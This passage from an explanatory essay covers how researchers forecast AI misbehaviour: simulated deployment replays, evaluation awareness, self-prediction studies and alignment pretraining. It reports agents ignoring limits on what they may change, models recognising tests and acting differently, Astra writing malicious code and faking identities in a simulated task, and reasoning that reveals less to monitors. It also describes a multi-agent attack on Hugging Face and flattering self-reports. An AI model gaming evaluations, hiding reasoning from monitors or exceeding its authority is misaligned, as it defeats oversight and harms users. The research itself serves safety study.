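- the original run, so that an identical command gets an identical result, including any error message;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can carry out commands safely;
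- a database of other commands and their results;
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything.

To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 the start of a task with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. If the simulation were perfect, GPT-5.4 would be wrong half the time. It mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6% of cases without the extra sources and in 49.5% with all of them.

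This shows that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell them apart, but a more capable model might. The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 and simulated tools, and it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. This tested the simulation rather than a forecast, because the model was already in use. For the next model, GPT-5.5, the paper gives forecasts but no later rates to compare them with.

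According to those forecasts, GPT-5.5 would be slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, though nearly always in minor ways. OpenAI traced much of the difference to particular habits that were more common in the new model, such as treating existing work as its own, ignoring limits on what it could change, and acting when the user had only asked a question. The repository's owner would find these details more useful than a single rate, because she could protect existing files and state clearly when she wants no changes.

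### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A realistic simulation also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 1% of the runs it takes for tests and in 10% of those it takes for real work. If it recognises 99% of tests, testers will observe a rate of

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10% = 1.09%

If it mistakes 5% of its real work for tests, the rate in use will be

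0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55%

A forecast based on the tests would be too low by a factor of about nine. Running more tests would only make the 1.09% estimate more precise. But if the agent suspected a test in 5% of the tests, the same rate as in real work, the testers would also observe 9.55%. So their forecast can be accurate even if the agent sometimes suspects a test, as long as it does so equally often in tests and in real work.

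In an experiment with GPT-5.2, Deployment Simulation came close to producing conversations that the model could not tell from real use. A separate copy of the model read complete transcripts and judged whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations. For traditional tests, which covered coding, mathematics, cheating and scheming, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The copy's reasoning suggests it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

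This measures only whether the model can recognise a test when asked. To see whether it thinks about tests while working, Williams and colleagues also searched its reasoning for metagaming, meaning any thoughts about how others oversee or grade its work. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% to 76% of alignment test runs. On every measure of evaluation awareness they used, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

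In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that it had begun itself. In an actual forecast, the new model continues a conversation that an older model began. The experiment can't rule out that the new model would detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

Schoen, of the independent evaluator Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that evaluation awareness has already influenced evaluations of current models' alignment. Apollo also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Apollo concluded that because Astra so often recognised tests, its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

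A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing there is real. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity task in a simulated environment. According to Transformer, Astra wrote malicious code and created fake identities to get developers to accept it. The institute noted that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might not act this way in a real one. But it added that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their authority. Without knowing how a model's suspicions affect its behaviour, a forecaster can't tell whether the rate of bad behaviour in tests is higher or lower than the rate in real use.

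### What a replay misses

Deployment Simulation can't measure behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as other methods for rare failures do.

The method also replays only one response at a time. In a real conversation, the user reacts to the new model's reply, and a small failure may lead to a larger one. The researchers say that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments, but those estimates covered misbehaviour that a grader can recognise in a single reply. Replaying single responses does not represent conduct like the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together.

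Many of the forecasts also depend on a model's written reasoning. For instance, the grader counts a fabricated fact when the model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates that it isn't. If the next model fabricates just as many facts but no longer writes down its doubts, the grader will find fewer fabrications both in the simulation and after the release. The forecast will then look accurate even though both rates are too low.

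OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. The system card presents the lower rate as evidence of better alignment, and other tests in it support that interpretation. But the rate may be lower partly because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

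OpenAI also built the models, chose the behaviours, wrote the grader's instructions and counted the outcomes. Registration limits how much a company can adjust its forecasts, and OpenAI reports its misses openly in the paper. Outsiders still can't check the count, because the conversations are private.

### Forecasts by outsiders

An outside auditor could replay public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to publish in exchange for free access. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with recent OpenAI models and compared the results with the models' real-world records.

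WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, but forecasts based on it were still informative. In the main paper's comparison, their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted, 64% of the time, which of two models would show more of a given misbehaviour. The WildChat data also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at roughly the rate that real users had encountered.

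Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. These figures cover more models than those in the main paper. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

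For the six behaviours most closely related to agents' work, such as misreporting a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. Short chats from 2023 contain few situations in which a model could misreport such work. An auditor of coding agents would need public records of agents at work, and somebody with private data would have to check how well forecasts based on those records match real use.

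Public conversations make it possible to compare models from different companies, which can't share their users' data with each other. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing alignment, the two rankings were almost identical. This is surprising, because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, while WildChat consists mostly of ordinary chats. Both may just be measuring how good a model is in general. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might favour OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed when they used OpenAI's o3 as the judge, but o3 could share that bias.

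## A model asked to predict itself

Replaying old conversations requires a large archive and a lot of computation. The owner of the repository could more easily describe the protected file to her agent and ask whether it would delete the file. She should ask in a separate conversation, because an answer that stays in the agent's context is an announced forecast and may change what the agent does. She also has to know whether the answer contains any information about her agent that she couldn't have learned by asking a different one.

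### Why a model might know, and why it might not

When an agent is asked to predict its own behaviour, the same weights produce both the answer and the behaviour. Given a description of a situation, the model might work out internally what it would do and report the result. Binder, Chua and colleagues call this self-simulation in *Looking Inward* (2024). Self-simulation would give the model privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same records of its behaviour doesn't have.

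Some self-reports do depend on what is happening inside a model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in Anthropic's Claude models. He then added this activity to a model while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspect that the models notice only that something is unusual. When they used prompts alone to push four open models towards a concept, the models often reported an injection.

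The main reason to doubt a model's predictions about itself is how models learn. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that they never observe their own internal states during training, although he shows that extra training can teach them to report some of these states. They do read a great deal about AI systems, so a model that answers "I would never delete a protected file" may be repeating what people write about well-behaved assistants, and a different model might give the same answer.

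### Predicting itself better than another model could

Binder and colleagues tested the two explanations by comparing how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it. They trained one model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second letter of its answer to a given prompt would be. They trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both models then predicted the first model's behaviour on kinds of task that neither had seen in this training, without writing out any reasoning first.

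Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training examples didn't close the gap.

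In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no further questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

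The advantage disappeared in the cases that would matter more to a user. The models couldn't predict the length of their replies or the name of the main character in a story they would write, perhaps because such long outputs are too much to simulate internally. In predicting whether Llama would change its answers under pressure, such as the question "Are you sure?", Llama was 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate. Binder and colleagues admit that anyone who wants to know a model's answer to a short prompt can run the model.

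### Objections and mixed results

Later studies disagree about whether the advantage is real. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another only because the two had different training data or learn in different ways. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the competition with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had to predict how their behaviour would change if a detail of the situation changed. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models also predict their own temperature setting no better than they predict that of other models.

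Singh and colleagues raise a different objection, that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states as such, whereas self-simulation may need only the model's ordinary computation. The distinction matters for questions about machine minds, but a forecaster can ignore it, because a self-simulation that gives the right answer would be as useful to her as a copy of the model running on another machine.

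The best recent evidence for privileged access comes from *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models without training them to predict themselves. Two of the four tasks were forecasts. In one, a model predicted a particular word among the first ten of its reply. In the other, it predicted which side of a moral dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. Across all four tasks, models generally did better on themselves than other models did on them (p = 0.021).

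GPT-5.2's predictions about the dilemmas were also closer to its eventual choices than the choices it made when it had to answer at once. Naphade and colleagues take this as proof that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But when they examined the internals of another model, they found that asking it for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the text, which they suggest leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, this analysis may be enough to bring the prediction closer to the later choice, without any self-knowledge.

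### Taking the self out of the question

All these tests concern single answers, so at best they support action forecasts. The owner would usually like a rate forecast, such as how often the agent deletes protected files in repositories of a certain kind. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can provide one. They used nine behavioural tests:

- factual knowledge;
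- giving up a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one;
- choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points;
- demographic bias in decisions such as loans;
- using forbidden tools under pressure;
- lying under pressure;
- breaking an airline's rules for a demanding customer;
- passing such customers on to a human;
- blackmail and similar acts when a model's goals are under threat.

Each test has several conditions. In the test about insistent users, for example, each condition is a school or university subject. The researchers measured how often the model gave up correct answers in each subject, then asked it to predict those rates. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if they increase together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The researchers tested nine models from six companies, and ran the three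 most capable both with and without reasoning.

Their main innovation was a set of controls that ask the same thing without the self. The table shows the average correlations.

| What the predictor sees | The model, about itself | The control |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 (same model, about AI agents in general) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, with the same record) |
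| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 (same model, about AI agents in general) |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.35 (average of other models' answers about themselves) |

Using the word "you" in the question added no detectable accuracy, though the gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is too small to show that the general question is better. A model's answers about itself correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (+0.25) as with its own (+0.27). The best predictor in the study was the average of the other models' measured rates, which reached +0.53 without asking any model for a prediction.

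A model can't show self-knowledge where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in the knowledge test is specific to each model, because models find the same subjects hard. In the airline tests, this share reaches about 97%. Asking the model about itself in those tests gave correlations 0.2 higher than asking about AI agents in general, which might reflect a little self-knowledge. But each correlation is based on only seven conditions, and both airline tests use the same recorded conversations.

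More capable models weren't detectably better at predicting themselves. In the four tests where the researchers could compare them, direct self-report improved by an average of 0.02, with an error range of −0.12 to +0.17. In other tests, some of these models couldn't be scored because their behaviour didn't vary. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never committed blackmail or the related acts in any condition. They may have recognised that they were being tested, but the study couldn't check this.

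### The flattering bias

The one clear effect of the word "you" was that models predicted more favourable results for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the six tests where a high rate is harmful, they gave themselves rates about 15 percentage points lower when working from a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. In the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves higher scores. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation, but they had predicted in advance that models would understate their harmful behaviour.

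The bias was worst in the test with forbidden tools, where direct self-reports were 42 points too low on average. In this test, questions about any named model produced denials regardless of the situation, but answers about AI agents in general still varied with the situation. An owner who wants to use such answers should therefore ask how often a capable AI agent, rather than the model itself, would delete the file, because this avoids much of the flattery with no detectable loss of accuracy.

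### What such correlations are worth

A forecaster who knows only an agent's average rate can predict that average for every condition. If she also has predictions that correlate with the actual rates at r, and rescales them optimally, her mean squared error falls by a fraction r². She can also use the predictions to guess which of two conditions has the higher rate. If predictions and rates are jointly normal, she will be right with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

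| Source of the prediction | Correlation | Reduction in squared error | Chance of ranking two conditions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct self-report | 0.04 | 0.2% | 51% |
| Self-prediction with the exact questions | 0.24 | 6% | 58% |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 8% | 59% |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 28% | 68% |

These figures are only a rough guide, because the correlations average over very different tests. But they show that a direct self-report is almost useless, and that even showing the model the exact questions helps only a little.

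Suppose the agent deletes the protected file in 20% of runs on average, and the rate varies between kinds of repository with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Always forecasting 20% gives a Brier score of 0.16. Of this, 0.15 comes from the randomness of single runs and 0.01 from ignoring the kind of repository. Self-predictions with a correlation of 0.24 remove 6% of that 0.01, which improves the score from 0.1600 to 0.1594.

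The owner would not get even this much from the raw answers. A correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so a model could understate every rate by 40 points and still have a correlation of 1. To correct such an error, she needs measured rates for some kinds of repository. Self-predictions may still help her choose which situations to test first, since a wrong guess there would do little harm.

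### Training a model on its own record

If models can't predict their own tendencies, developers might train them to do so. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own measured behaviour, including how readily they agreed with statements. The models became better at predicting this tendency, even for categories that weren't in the training data. Llama's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93 and Gemma's from 0.76 to 0.95.

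However, the training also changed how readily the models agreed. The record describes the model before training, so a model that learns it perfectly may be wrong about itself afterwards. After training, Qwen's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour but only 0.85 with its new. Blandfort and Pawar say that the predictions of Llama, whose behaviour changed most, also partly describe its old behaviour. The evidence for Llama is weaker, because its predictions matched its new behaviour better than its old.

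A developer could measure the new behaviour and train the model again, but that might change the behaviour again. She would be looking for a fixed point, meaning a prediction that stays correct after the model is trained on it. An announced forecast must also stay correct after it influences behaviour, but here the influence comes through changes to the model's weights. Gemma came close to a fixed point after one round of training because its behaviour hardly changed.

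Learning to predict agreement also didn't consistently improve predictions in the other tests. Some apparent gains had another cause. Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41, but training had also made Gemma more typical, so the average of other models' behaviour predicted Gemma's behaviour better, by 0.12. Only the remaining 0.29 can count as self-knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained Llama in the way Binder and colleagues had trained their models. Its accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its self-reported rates barely rose, from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model already computes something about its next answer while it reads the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report this, whereas no single computation represents its rate across many situations. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it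 would account for much of the disagreement between the studies, since those that found privileged access mostly tested predictions of single answers.

### When predictions enter the training data

A forecast can also reach a model without anybody intending it. Developers train models on text from the internet, which includes research papers and fiction about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. If a model learns from this text how people expect an AI to behave, and then behaves that way, the text is a self-fulfilling forecast.

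Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, with only the material about AI differing. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most material about AI removed. The third was trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents in which AI systems misbehaved, and the fourth on the ordinary text plus artificial documents in which they resisted the temptation to misbehave. The artificial documents made up about 1% of the total.

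The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described 4,174 situations to it, and offered a good and a bad action in each. They had written thousands of artificial documents to match each of 2,671 situations, and none for the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
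|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that stories of good behaviour help is much stronger than the evidence that stories of misbehaviour harm. Extra documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate of bad actions by only six points, to 51%, and had no effect on questions without matching documents. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so 51% doesn't show a preference for bad actions. Removing ordinary text about AI lowered the rate on both sets of questions, which is better evidence of harm.

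Tice and colleagues then trained all four models further on the same example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target in later training. In other versions of the experiment, though, some of the harm lasted.

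The models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) addressed some of these limitations with a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers made three copies of a model that had finished its initial training. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about misbehaving AI, and the third on none. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

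On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic chats, the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AI did about as well as the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI, and on one test it did better. On tasks with tools, all three had about the same average score. The experiment used far fewer documents than the original study and added them later, so it doesn't rule out an effect from years of public writing about AI, but it suggests that later training can outweigh such text.

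The two studies may also have measured different things. Tice and colleagues say their questions measure how the model predicts an AI assistant will behave, so the answers are closer to a self-report than to a record of conduct. Documents about well-behaved AI could therefore lead a model to predict better behaviour from itself without changing what it does with its tools. A developer who adds such documents should expect more reassuring self-reports, and would have to measure the agent's behaviour to find out whether they are true.
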